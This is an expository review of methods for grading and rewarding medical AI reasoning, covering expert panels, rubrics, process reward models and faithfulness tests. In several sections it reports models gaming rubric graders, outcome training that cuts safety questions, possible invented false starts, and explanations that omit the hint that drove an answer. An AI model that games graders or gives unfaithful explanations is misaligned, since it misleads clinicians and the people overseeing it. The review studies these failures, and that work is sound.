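In the woman's case, the question might describe her doctor planning to prescribe a penicillin, then learning that she had a mild rash after taking one as a child. Does this make the drug much less, slightly less or no less suitable? If ten experts split 6, 3 and 1, the options score 6/6 = 1, 3/6 = 0.5 and 1/6 = 0.17.

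Partial credit makes the test fairer, but training on it would still discourage minority answers. If two of a model's four answers pick the majority's option and the other two pick different minority options, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.17. GRPO then gives advantages of +0.94, +0.94, −0.47 and −1.41. Training therefore discourages an option that three of the ten experts chose, and a model that maximises this reward will always choose the majority's option. To avoid this, a developer could give full credit to any option that at least three experts chose, although the threshold would be arbitrary. Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016) note in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* that researchers have proposed several scoring methods, based on different ideas of what the test measures.

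A small panel can also have a majority by chance. If experts are evenly divided between two options, a panel of ten will have a majority about three times out of four.

Language models often miss the option most experts choose on disputed questions. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, the models' first choices for early breast cancer matched those of the St. Gallen 2025 expert panel 54 to 64 per cent of the time. When the models' second choices also counted, agreement rose to 77 to 89 per cent, excluding questions with only two options. In some of the first-choice mismatches, the model may therefore have ranked two reasonable treatments in the opposite order from the panel. For tumours that respond to hormones, first-choice agreement was only 49 per cent.

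Panels are expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, ChatGPT-4o wrote a 32-question script concordance test, and six models supplied the key used to score 25 medical students. But models may not reproduce the experts' disagreements, which are the reason for having a panel. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* compared models with an international panel on what surgeons should report about their operations. The models ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts, but they tended to endorse everything and did not reliably separate the items the experts agreed on from those they disputed.

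### Turning advice into a rubric

Panel scoring needs a fixed set of options, and most advice doesn't come as a choice between options. If the woman asks what she should do, a good reply might cover the antibiotic, the reasons for admission and the symptoms that should worry her. A rubric breaks such a reply into criteria that a grader can mark one at a time. Each criterion has a number of points, which is negative for things that the reply should not contain. The usual score is

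score = points for all the criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

with anything below 0 raised to 0. This invented rubric for the woman has 25 positive points:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names an antibiotic that the hospital's guidance permits | +8 | Met | Met |
| Asks about drug allergies before prescribing | +7 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends hospital treatment and explains why | +6 | Not met | Met |
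| Says which symptoms need urgent attention | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Says that the radiograph rules out cancer | −5 | Not met | Not met |

Answer A scores 15/25 = 0.60 and answer B scores 18/25 = 0.72. Adding the claim that the radiograph rules out cancer would have lowered B's score to 13/25 = 0.52. The rubric accommodates the two permitted antibiotics by awarding the 8 points for either one.

But the rubric's author has made several medical decisions. The third criterion assumes that the woman should be in hospital, which doctors might dispute. The weights matter as much. If the question about allergies were worth 12 points instead of 7, A would score 20/30 = 0.67 and B would score 18/30 = 0.60, so A would overtake B. And because scores can't go below 0, a dangerous reply with a total of −10 scores the same as an empty one.

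OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known collection of medical rubrics. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. It has 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, and covers seven themes and five aspects of quality. The leading models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

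### How well graders and doctors agree

A rubric still relies on judgement, because a person or model has to decide whether a reply meets each criterion. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently people and models make these decisions. They collected 2,756 cases in which a verified physician had answered a patient's or colleague's question in an online medical community. A small language model turned each physician's advice into criteria, 16,702 in total, with weights between −10 and 10. GPT-4.1 then graded replies against these criteria.

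Two physicians checked the 292 criteria for 50 cases. One judged 96 per cent of the criteria accurate and relevant, and the other 91 per cent. When they marked models' answers against the criteria, their agreement with each other was an F1 score of 0.89, averaged over "met" and "not met". The automatic grader's agreement with the physicians was 0.76. The grader therefore disagrees with a physician noticeably more often than a second physician would, even on narrow yes-or-no questions.

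Over whole cases, the grader's scores correlated at 0.54 with the physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a model judge without a rubric. This favours rubrics, but the sample of 50 cases is small. The approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals are 0.31 to 0.71 for the grader and zero to 0.50 for the judge without a rubric.

The criteria also share the limits of their source. If the physician who replied online recommended one of two good treatments, a criterion may require that treatment, and the rubric then has the same weakness as the oncologist's decision in San Francisco. A hurried reply will also lead to a short rubric.

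Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the errors in each leading model's 100 lowest-scoring cases. In 35 to 48 per cent of them, the model had neglected or failed to integrate the patient's circumstances, such as another illness or a drug the patient could not take. Such errors are easy to miss with general criteria, so a useful rubric has to be specific to the patient.

### Training on rubrics

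Developers also use rubrics as rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, which the San Francisco team cites as an example, criteria written for each question replace a single right-or-wrong check. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained medical models with both kinds of reward. For 10,000 multiple-choice questions, a program checked the chosen option. For another 10,000 open-ended tasks, GPT-5 Chat wrote each task from a published case report, along with up to eight criteria. It then checked the criteria against the report and removed tasks whose criteria were invented or clinically unreasonable. During training, an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned from GPT-4.1's marks graded the answers to these tasks.

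In one of these tasks, the model has to write a surgeon a referral letter for a 28-year-old woman with a bulging artery in her arm. It earns 10 points for beginning with an exact prescribed sentence, 10 for recognising that her poor kidney function is a reason to avoid a scan with iodine contrast, and 10 for recommending open surgery and comparing it with a stent. A program could check the opening sentence perfectly, but few doctors would consider it as important as protecting her kidneys. The third criterion favours open surgery, although some surgeons might prefer a stent.

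The instructions to GPT-5 Chat included a sample rubric for a skin infection caught in the tropics. One criterion subtracts 8 points from a reply that stresses the need to confirm the diagnosis and explains how. This is good advice, so the minus sign is probably a mistake, but a grader that follows the rubric would penalise the advice every time.

Chen and colleagues trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on each kind of task alone to separate the effects of the two rewards. HealthBench scores range from 0 to 100, and the Medbullets and MedXpertQA columns show percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

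| Training reward | HealthBench | Medbullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.1 | 30.7 | 11.7 |
| Matching the right option | 24.2 | 64.5 | 24.8 |
| Rubrics | 63.7 | 44.8 | 12.5 |
| Both | 65.4 | 64.0 | 24.9 |

Training the model to pick the right option hardly improved its open-ended advice. Training it with rubrics nearly tripled its HealthBench score but barely changed its accuracy on MedXpertQA, the hardest of the exam tests. The two rewards evidently improve different skills. Combining them gave good results on all three tests, though the combined version also had twice as many training tasks.

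Part of the improvement on HealthBench may come from learning what the grader scores highly. GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench test, and the training grader had learned to imitate it. The same starting model, trained with both rewards and sample answers from a stronger teacher, reached 67.2 on HealthBench, against 57.8 for GPT-6 Astra. But on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinician tasks with a different grader, it scored 37.1, against 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra.

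HealthBench Professional also adjusts for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. Every extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 2.94 points out of 100. The tasks differ too, so the contrast can't be attributed to the grader alone. The largest HuatuoGPT-3 model, with 27 billion parameters and more training data, beat GPT-6 Astra on both tests, scoring 70.1 and 71.4. But it scored 48.1 per cent on MedXpertQA, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 64.4. A model can evidently become very good at writing replies that score well on rubrics while having less medical knowledge than its competitors.

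### Checking what the model did before it decided

Some steps in an open task still have a definite answer. Nobody can prove which of the two permitted antibiotics is better for the woman, but a program can search the conversation to check whether the model asked about her allergies and kidney function before it prescribed one. Kidney function matters because it affects the dose of many antibiotics. The colon cancer simulation logs the facts that the agent retrieved, so a program could run similar checks there, although the team left this to the judge.

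The simulated patients of Murphy and Saenz show why these checks matter. In their study of November 2026, a 4-billion-parameter model called MedGemma handled urgent chest or abdominal pain, requests for repeat prescriptions, and doses of blood thinners. It could ask about one finding at a time and then had to choose an action. Each question cost 0.03, so the reward was

reward = value of the action − 0.03 × number of questions

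For example, a patient wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can be risky when the kidneys are failing. The best strategy in the simulator is to ask whether kidney function has declined, how severely, and whether the patient is dehydrated, and then adjust the dose. This strategy earns 0.90 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.81.

Murphy and Saenz compared training on this reward alone with training that also gave credit for informative questions. They measured uncertainty about the patient's hidden condition by its entropy, which is zero when only one condition is possible and highest when all are equally likely. The extra credit was λ times the fall in entropy after each answer. They used this credit only in training, so the rewards in the table are comparable.

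| Task and training | Mean reward | Mean reward, high-risk patients | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent pain, before training | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Urgent pain, outcome reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Urgent pain, with credit for questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Repeat prescriptions, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Repeat prescriptions, outcome reward | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
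| Repeat prescriptions, with credit for questions | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

In both tasks, training on the outcome reward raised the average reward, but the model asked fewer questions and did worse with high-risk patients. In one emergency, the best strategy was to ask four questions and start emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. After outcome training, the model's most common response was to ask one question and admit the patient, for a reward of 0.17. The average still rose despite such failures because emergencies were rare. The evidence on high-risk patients is therefore limited, since the test included only two out of 60 for urgent pain and seven out of 60 for repeat prescriptions.

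Giving the model credit for its questions helped with urgent pain. Among the 35 patients at moderate risk, the share with at least one of twelve attempts close to the best possible reward rose from 38 to 67 per cent, averaged over three training runs. The credit did little for repeat prescriptions, where the model still dropped more than a third of the questions it had learned to ask.

The right amount of credit is also hard to set. In the blood-thinner task, a useful question reduced the entropy by about 0.33. With λ = 0.1, it received 0.033 in credit, just over the penalty for asking it, and the model asked 2.7 questions on average, close to the best strategy's 2.8. The model asked 1.2 questions with λ = 0.03 and 4.1 with λ = 0.2.

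A fixed requirement avoids this balancing. Murphy and Saenz suggest deterministic checks for dose calculations, contraindications, drug interactions, monitoring and the minimum information needed for a decision. A developer could withhold the whole reward from any answer that prescribes an antibiotic for the woman without asking about allergies. Under the invented rubric, answer B beat answer A despite omitting this question. A second check could compare the prescribed drug with the recorded allergies, to stop a model from asking and then ignoring the reply.

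Doctors would still have to choose the requirements and their exceptions. If the woman had sepsis, she might need her first dose before the laboratory had measured her kidney function. A rule that always required the result first would then reward a dangerous delay.

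## Judging a step without a reference

A rubric or fixed requirement works only if somebody has decided in advance what a good answer must contain. Most steps in a written argument have neither a rubric nor a recorded answer. To grade a model's statement that the woman's fever and opacity point to pneumonia, a developer has to rely on something else, such as another model's opinion, the rest of the argument or a library of medical texts.

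### Asking a model whether the step is right

The simplest grader is a model judge that reads the case and marks each step correct or incorrect. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such judges on 40 real cases from children's urology. A small model had recommended what to do next in each case and explained why, and the researchers split its explanations into 305 segments. Two physicians, one with more than 25 years of experience, marked 160 segments as correct, 74 as incorrect and 71 as uncertain, which meant vague, incomplete or only partly true. The researchers named this dataset UroReason and counted both incorrect and uncertain segments as problematic. For comparison, the judges also marked 916 steps from solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

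| Model judge | Maths: good steps accepted | Maths: bad steps caught | Urology: good segments accepted | Urology: problematic segments caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.3% | 85.7% | 81.9% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.2% | 45.6% | 90.0% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 74.8% | 70.0% | 93.1% | 28.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 97.4% | 36.5% | 98.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.4% | 53.0% | 95.0% | 20.7% |
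| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 98.9% | 22.2% | 97.5% | 15.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.3% | 53.5% | 97.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 97.0% | 30.6% | 95.6% | 4.1% |

Every judge caught a smaller share of the bad steps in urology than in mathematics, though for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the difference was only five points. The paper's summary gives the urology range as 0.04 to 0.41, which leaves out GPT-5.4-mini's 0.43.

Qwen3-30B accepted 95.6 per cent of the good segments and 95.9 per cent of the problematic ones, so using its approval as a reward would reinforce good and bad reasoning almost equally. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more useful, but 86 of the 230 segments it accepted were problematic.

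Some of this over-acceptance may come from the instructions. The judges were told to flag segments that were inappropriate, unsupported, contradicted or inconsistent, while the physicians also objected to vague and incomplete ones. But a judge that flagged all 74 incorrect segments and accepted all 71 uncertain ones would have caught 51 per cent of the problematic segments, and none of the eight reached that. Even GPT-5.4-mini, which caught 63, must have accepted at least 11 that the physicians considered incorrect. None of the eight was its developer's strongest model, so a stronger one might miss fewer.

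Such errors are easy to miss because the wrong conclusion can sound sensible. In one case, a patient had recovered from testicular pain, and a scan had shown a mild varicocele (enlarged veins beside the testicle). The model cited these facts correctly, recommended reassurance and concluded that no more imaging was needed. The physicians marked this conclusion incorrect because the patient needed a yearly ultrasound to track the size of the testicle.

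### Checking whether the argument supports itself

Kohli and colleagues also tried a narrower test, which checks only whether each statement has support earlier in the same argument. A language model looks at one or two earlier statements at a time and labels their relation to a later one:

- Entailment: the earlier statements establish the later one.
- Implied: they make it plausible without establishing it.
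- Neutral: they give it too little support.
- Contradiction: they cannot be true if it is true.

A program then works backwards from each statement to check whether it traces back to the case description, which needs no support of its own. Entailment and implied relations count as support. If a statement has several possible sets of supporting statements, one set is enough, provided every statement in it also traces back to the case description.

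The program labels a statement "supported" if it finds such a set, "unsupported" if there are sets but all of them fail, and an "orphan" if there are none. A contradicted statement also fails the audit. The table applies these rules to an invented argument about the woman with the opacity.

| Statement | Possible support | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Her film shows an opacity in the right lower lobe | The case description (entailment) | Supported |
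| 2. She has a fever | The case description (entailment) | Supported |
| 3. She probably has pneumonia | 1 and 2 together (implied) | Supported |
| 4. She is allergic to penicillin | None | Orphan |
| 5. She needs an antibiotic that is not a penicillin | 3 and 4 together (implied) | Unsupported |

Statement 5 would be a reasonable conclusion if both its premises held, but it fails because statement 4 has no support. If statement 5 were only that she needs an antibiotic, it would have passed, because statement 3 is enough to support that.

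A false premise can still pass if later steps follow from it. The faulty CURB-65 chain gave the woman a point for her breathing rate of 24. The labelling model may accept that point as implied by her chart, since 24 is fairly fast. The total follows from the point, so the program would label both statements as supported. Similarly, if her chart contained another patient's urea result, every conclusion drawn from it could pass. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that the labels describe an argument's structure and do not establish that it is true.

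The audit can also reject true statements. In the varicocele case, it rejected the advice against imaging, which depended on unsupported claims, but also two statements that the physicians had marked as correct. One possible cause is a rule that discards an implied relation unless the nearest supporting statement is one or two statements earlier. The case description comes first, so a late statement whose link to it is only implied loses that support.

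The same rule may help explain why the audit labelled 38 to 46 per cent of the urology segments as orphans, compared with 26 to 32 per cent of the mathematics steps. Kohli and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible clinical claims that the argument never connects to the case. But support in the medical arguments was also more often implied than entailed, and the rule discards only implied relations.

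The next table compares the audit with direct judging by the same four models. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, show how much more often a good segment passed than a problematic one.

| Model | Audit: good segments accepted | Audit: problematic segments caught | Difference in pass rates, audit | Difference in pass rates, direct judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.5% | 64.1% | 16.6 points | 15.7 points |
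| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.3% | 58.6% | 14.9 points | 7.8 points |
| Gemma 4 | 51.9% | 60.7% | 12.6 points | 21.6 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.4% | 51.0% | 10.4 points | −0.3 points |

The paper's main measure is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the first two columns. It rose for all four models, from 0.08–0.37 with direct judging to 0.55–0.58 with the audit. Tossing a coin for each segment would score 0.50, so the audit's scores are only 0.05 to 0.08 above chance. A judge that accepts nearly everything scores very low on this measure, even if its few rejections are well chosen.

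The audit widened the difference in pass rates between good and problematic segments for the two weakest judges, hardly changed it for GPT-OSS-120B and narrowed it for Gemma 4. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged directly, the difference was 30.7 points. Randomly rejecting 42 per cent of the segments that Claude accepted would, on average, leave 52.5 per cent of the good segments accepted and 65 per cent of the problematic ones caught, slightly better than the best audit. The audit's advantage is that a doctor can see which premise lacks support.

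### Labelling steps with the guidelines to hand

A grader can also learn from examples of good and bad steps, if someone can afford to label enough of them. A common shortcut in mathematics is to have a model finish the solution several times from each step. The step counts as good if any attempt reaches the right answer, or its score is the share of attempts that do. On a hard case, this method penalises sound early steps, because the model may make an unrelated mistake later.

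Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, labelled medical steps with the help of retrieved documents instead. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a question, its correct answer, a chain of reasoning, and passages retrieved from guidelines, textbooks and other references. Gemini marked each step 1 or 0, which cost about $20 in total. A model with 8 billion parameters then learned to predict these marks from the same material without the answer.

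The finished grader therefore needs no reference, but its training labels depended on one. Gemini's published instructions described the solutions as wrong and required a score of 0 for any explanation that did not match the known answer. If the woman's biopsy had shown lung cancer, a careful step towards a diagnosis of pneumonia would probably have scored 0 too.

To test the labels, two senior medical students marked 180 steps from six questions, and a physician settled the final marks. On the three easier questions, Gemini's labels correlated with these marks at 0.74, and the two kinds of label from repeated attempts correlated at 0.64 and 0.70. On the three harder questions, the correlation was 0.71 for Gemini's labels but fell to 0.34 and 0.31 for the others. Six questions is a very small sample, but the drop is what one would expect if repeated attempts undervalue sound steps in hard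 cases.

Yun and colleagues used the grader mainly to choose among 64 answers to the same question. They scored each chain of reasoning by its weakest step and weighted its answer's vote by that score. On MedQA, a Llama model scored 68.8 per cent on average with a single answer, 74.9 with an ordinary majority vote and 78.2 with the weighted vote. The grader contributed about a third of the gain over a single answer. Graders trained on labels from repeated attempts added less than a point to the majority vote. A version of Med-PRM without retrieved passages also did better than those graders, so part of the benefit came from Gemini's judgement rather than the guidelines.

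### Finding planted errors

A grader may be good at choosing answers without recognising bad steps. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether graders can recognise bad steps. It has 6,500 questions, each with a correct chain of reasoning and a corrupted copy. Language models inserted errors of 14 types into the copies, for example by deleting a safety check, changing a number or inventing a test result. One corrupted chain cites a blood marker that nobody had measured and still reaches the right diagnosis, immature teratoma, an ovarian tumour.

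Eighty-six physicians reviewed the candidate chains. On a subset that two physicians marked independently, they agreed on 84.7 per cent of the steps (Cohen's kappa 0.69). The team adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped 1,600 candidates whose corrections failed this vote. This probably removed some physicians' mistakes, but it may also have removed errors that physicians recognise and models do not, which are the most important errors to include in a medical benchmark.

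A grader's overall score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct steps. The table shows how well graders do each on the corrupted chains, where about a third of the steps are wrong.

| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Erroneous steps caught | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74.3% | 79.0% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.1% | 82.5% | 73.7 |
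| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 64.0% | 67.8 |
| Med-PRM | 39.9% | 83.8% | 56.1 |
| Meditron3-8B | 96.4% | 9.7% | 46.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 15.9% | 85.7% | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark | 95.2% | 75.7% | 86.6 |

Meditron3-8B accepts nearly everything, as the judges in urology did, but several other models reject many correct steps. QwQ-32B rejects 84 per cent of them and Med-PRM rejects 60 per cent. Over-acceptance therefore seems to depend on the model, its instructions and the kind of error.

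Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. By the team's own rules, 97 per cent of the corrupted chains fall into the two most severe grades, while nearly half of the problematic segments in UroReason were only vague or incomplete. Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple word-based classifier on single steps, without the question or the rest of the chain. It scored 67.6 on a matched subset of steps, so wording alone is enough to detect many of the errors.

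Training a grader on the benchmark produced by far the highest score, but that grader was weakest at noticing omissions. It caught 97.5 per cent of steps with altered numbers, 68.8 per cent of those with a missing safety check and only 53.4 per cent of those with a missing prerequisite. It would probably catch a wrong dose of the woman's antibiotic, but would be less likely to notice that nobody had asked about her allergies.

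The grader that was better at finding errors helped less in choosing answers. When Zheng and colleagues used it to weight the votes of 64 answers from the same Llama model, MedQA accuracy rose by one point, from 75.1 to 76.1 per cent. Med-PRM had added 3.4 points in its own test. The two tests may have differed in other ways, including the use of retrieved passages. Even so, the contrast suggests that Med-PRM's scores partly predict whether the final answer is right, which would fit the way its labels were obtained.

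### Letting the grader search

Med-PRM receives one set of passages before it starts grading. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, built a grader called Med-TIV that can search while grading. Given a chain of reasoning, it generates a query about a doubtful claim, retrieves text from research abstracts and textbooks, and can then search again. Finally, it gives one verdict on whether the whole chain is free of errors.

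The team trained Med-TIV with a variant of GRPO, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label for the whole chain and its output followed the required format. This required no labels for individual steps or good searches. The paper describes the chain labels as human-annotated, but they come from the Med-PRM training data and appear to record only whether the chain reached the right answer. If so, a chain that reached the right answer by luck counted as error-free, and training taught Med-TIV to predict whether the answer was right rather than to find unsound steps.

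Med-TIV worked well for choosing answers. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.0 per cent on MedQA with a single answer and 66.4 per cent with a majority vote among 32. Limiting the vote to answers from reasoning chains that Med-TIV accepted raised accuracy to 75.3 per cent, compared with 70.0 per cent when Med-PRM graded the chains.

Searching accounted for little of this gain. The team also trained a version of the grader that could not search.

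| Model that wrote the answers | One answer, no grader | Trained grader, no search | Trained grader with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.96% | 69.60% | 70.54% |
| AlphaMed-7B | 71.01% | 76.12% | 77.14% |

These figures do not match the main results, probably because the settings differed. In both rows, search added about one percentage point, or roughly 13 of MedQA's 1,273 questions, a gain small enough to be chance. The larger gains in the middle column come from training the grader and presumably also from having several answers to choose from.

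### Rewarding good use of evidence

In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reason, search and answer in separate turns. A model judge marked each turn against whichever of 15 yes-or-no criteria applied. Clinicians helped draft the criteria from the five stages of evidence-based medicine. The team then merged or removed criteria that overlapped or that nearly every answer met or failed, and a medical expert edited the result. The table summarises the criteria, with the average percentage met by a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training.

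| Stage | What the judge looks for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | A restated clinical question, the findings that decide it, and a question narrow enough to answer | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| Acquire | A search aimed at a named gap, progress beyond earlier searches, and a query that keeps key details such as the patient's age group | 30.2 | 53.9 |
| Appraise | Claims that match the passages they cite, mention of conflicts between passages, and an admission when the passages do not answer the question | 26.1 | 48.5 |
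| Apply | A check that the evidence fits this patient, options ruled out with a citation, and preference for the most direct or authoritative source | 23.3 | 41.4 |
| Assess | Uncertainty where evidence is weak, a tempting first idea checked and dropped, and a relevant trade-off | 9.0 | 19.1 |

These marks enter training through a small addition to the usual GRPO advantage:

advantage of a step = advantage of the final answer + 0.05 × advantage of the step on the criteria

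The second term compares a step with others that followed similar search results. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, so each answer has an advantage of +1 or −1. A step in a wrong answer that scores one standard deviation above comparable steps then gets an advantage of −0.95, so training still discourages it. The criteria matter more when the answers are all right or all wrong, because the first term is then zero.

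Despite the small weight, accuracy over seven medical tests rose substantially. The smaller model in the table has 1.7 billion parameters.

| Training | Smaller model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None, but able to search | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Rewards for right answers only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Criteria averaged over the whole answer | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Criteria applied to each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

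Most of the gain came from scoring each step separately. With a single score for the whole answer, a good early search could lose credit because the model later misread a passage. The average advantage over rewarding only correct answers was 5.8 points (the paper's introduction gives 10.8, but its tables don't support this). When the models first learned from a stronger model's worked examples, the advantage fell to 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger one.

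Higher scores on the criteria are weaker evidence of better reasoning. The judge can compare a cited claim with its passage, but most other criteria reward visible habits. A model that recognises the woman's pneumonia immediately would fail the criterion about dropping a tempting first idea, so it could learn to invent a false start. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may satisfy the criteria and still make unsupported claims.

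### Does a search make a step checkable?

For a general medical fact, a search often supplies the missing reference. Yun and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy with too much fluid around the fetus. The model attributed the excess to a blockage in the fetus's urethra, but according to a retrieved passage, this blockage leads to too little fluid. Med-PRM's score fell sharply at that step, while a grader without the passage still rated the step fairly highly. A search could also catch the false CURB-65 premise that would pass the audit, because any list of the criteria gives the correct threshold.

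But the passage has to be current. In one FaithMed example, a 12-year-old with leprosy has four numb patches of skin. The trained model found a passage that defined the milder form as having up to five patches, chose two drugs and rejected a third, clofazimine. Its claims matched its sources, but the World Health Organization's 2018 guidelines recommend all three drugs for both forms. Med-TIV likewise warns that its library may lack recent findings and regional guidelines.

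A passage is not enough to check other steps, such as comparing pneumonia with a collapsed lobe or choosing between two permitted antibiotics. A medical library also contains nothing about the woman's urea last month or her allergies. Exam questions normally supply every fact about the patient that the answer requires, so the gains on MedQA are weak evidence of performance on incomplete charts. If a model writes that the woman is allergic to penicillin and a grader finds no allergy recorded in her chart, the grader can withhold credit, but the claim could still be true.

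## Whether a correct step shaped the answer

Suppose the woman's chart does record a penicillin allergy, and the model mentions it before recommending a different kind of antibiotic. The step matches the chart, but the model may recommend that drug for every case of pneumonia, whether or not the patient has an allergy. Its sentence about the allergy would then be correct but mislead her doctor about why it chose the drug.

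A model relies on a step if changing the step could change its answer. Comparing the step with a reference can't show this. The test is to change the chart or the model's written reasoning, for example, and see whether the answer changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this point about checklists, which verify what a model stated but not why.

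### Editing the question

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on 14 models and four medical benchmarks, using 30 kinds of edit. Thirteen kinds change the question, for example by turning "reports" into "does not report" or "mild" into "severe". The other 17 change the model's reasoning, and the model then continues from the edited text.

Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide on a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the team changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose acetazolamide.

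The team's main measure counts cases like this one. It covers edits that change a patient's age or sex, negate a finding or reverse its severity:

Chain-Decoupling Rate = edited questions where the reasoning does not mention the change and the answer stays the same ÷ all edited questions

A program checks whether the reasoning mentions the change, usually by searching for the new word. The table gives the results for 10,615 edited questions.

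| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the change | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The 72.9 per cent covers 11 of the 14 models. It leaves out GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 because the team had stored only their answers to the edited questions.

Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Two doctors reviewed 197 edited questions, and in none did both think the edit had clearly made another answer correct. The evidence of a problem is so far only that the reasoning seldom mentioned the change. But good reasoning doesn't repeat every detail. A model could account for a change in the patient's age from 40 to 75, find that it makes no difference and leave it out, and the case would still count as decoupling. A language model that judged whether the reasoning used the change gave a similar rate, 74.3 per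 cent, but it can't detect anything left unwritten either. It would help to know how often the reasoning mentioned the original detail before the edit.

Two models that wrote only about 21 words of reasoning had rates of 89 and 96 per cent, and leaving them out lowers the overall rate to 68.5 per cent. A low rate isn't necessarily good. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, at 25.6 per cent, mainly because 52.5 per cent of its answers changed without any mention of the edit.

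### Corrupting the reasoning or removing it

The edits to the reasoning included cutting it in half, deleting a step, changing a number, inserting an irrelevant sentence and swapping two steps. On average, these edits changed accuracy by less than two percentage points for 12 of the 14 models. Seven models did slightly better with corrupted reasoning, and the largest drop in accuracy was 4.1 points.

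Accuracy can stay steady even when many answers change, because some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Cutting Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning short changed 26 per cent of its answers, and deleting a step changed 14 per cent. But replacing some words with synonyms changed 18 per cent, so its answers may depend on the wording as much as on the content. For Qwen2.5-7B, deleting a step changed 15 per cent of answers, while inserting an irrelevant sentence changed only 3 per cent, which suggests that some of the deleted steps affected its answers.

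Xu and colleagues also had nine models answer without writing any reasoning. The median model scored 0.4 points higher that way, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1 points higher.

We would expect these results if the models had often reached an answer before they started to write. A model that has learned which drug prevents mountain sickness doesn't need to work it out. A doctor may likewise recognise the woman's pneumonia at a glance and write down good reasons afterwards. The models also still had the question in their input, so they could repair damaged reasoning or solve the problem again. The results therefore show that they could do without the original reasoning, but they may still have used it the first time. Written steps probably matter more in long calculations, which exam questions seldom require. The models in the audit are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

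The team calls reasoning "decorative" when it does not cause the answer. To be unfaithful, the reasoning must also misdescribe what did cause the answer, and these tests don't show whether it does.

### Planting a known cause

Hints are a better test of whether an explanation is unfaithful, because the experimenters know what changed the answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 exam questions, each with a hint that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74 to 85 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. An explanation that omits the hint leaves out the main reason for the answer, even if every finding in it matches the patient's chart.

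In another experiment, the models quoted evidence from the question for each step, and the team hid one quotation at a time. Only about 10 per cent of these removals changed the answer. ChatGPT's accuracy fell by about two points, so the removals did more harm than good overall. The paper reports that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, but it compares the share of wrong answers that were corrected with the share of right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT started with only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones.

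### How training can widen the gap

A process reward depends only on the text of an answer, not on how the model reached its diagnosis. Suppose a model writes "there is an opacity in the right lower lobe" in two answers. In one, the diagnosis depends on that sentence, while in the other the model would have made the same diagnosis without it. If the two answers have identical text, they get the same reward, so GRPO can't favour the one that used the finding.

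A model that can already reach the correct diagnosis can therefore raise its reward by adding text that matches the reference, much as it could by padding its reasoning with normal findings. *CX-Mind* (2025) describes a chest X-ray model that gets a higher reward when its reasoning shares words with the radiologist's report, provided the final answer is right. This reward doesn't test whether the reasoning led to the answer.

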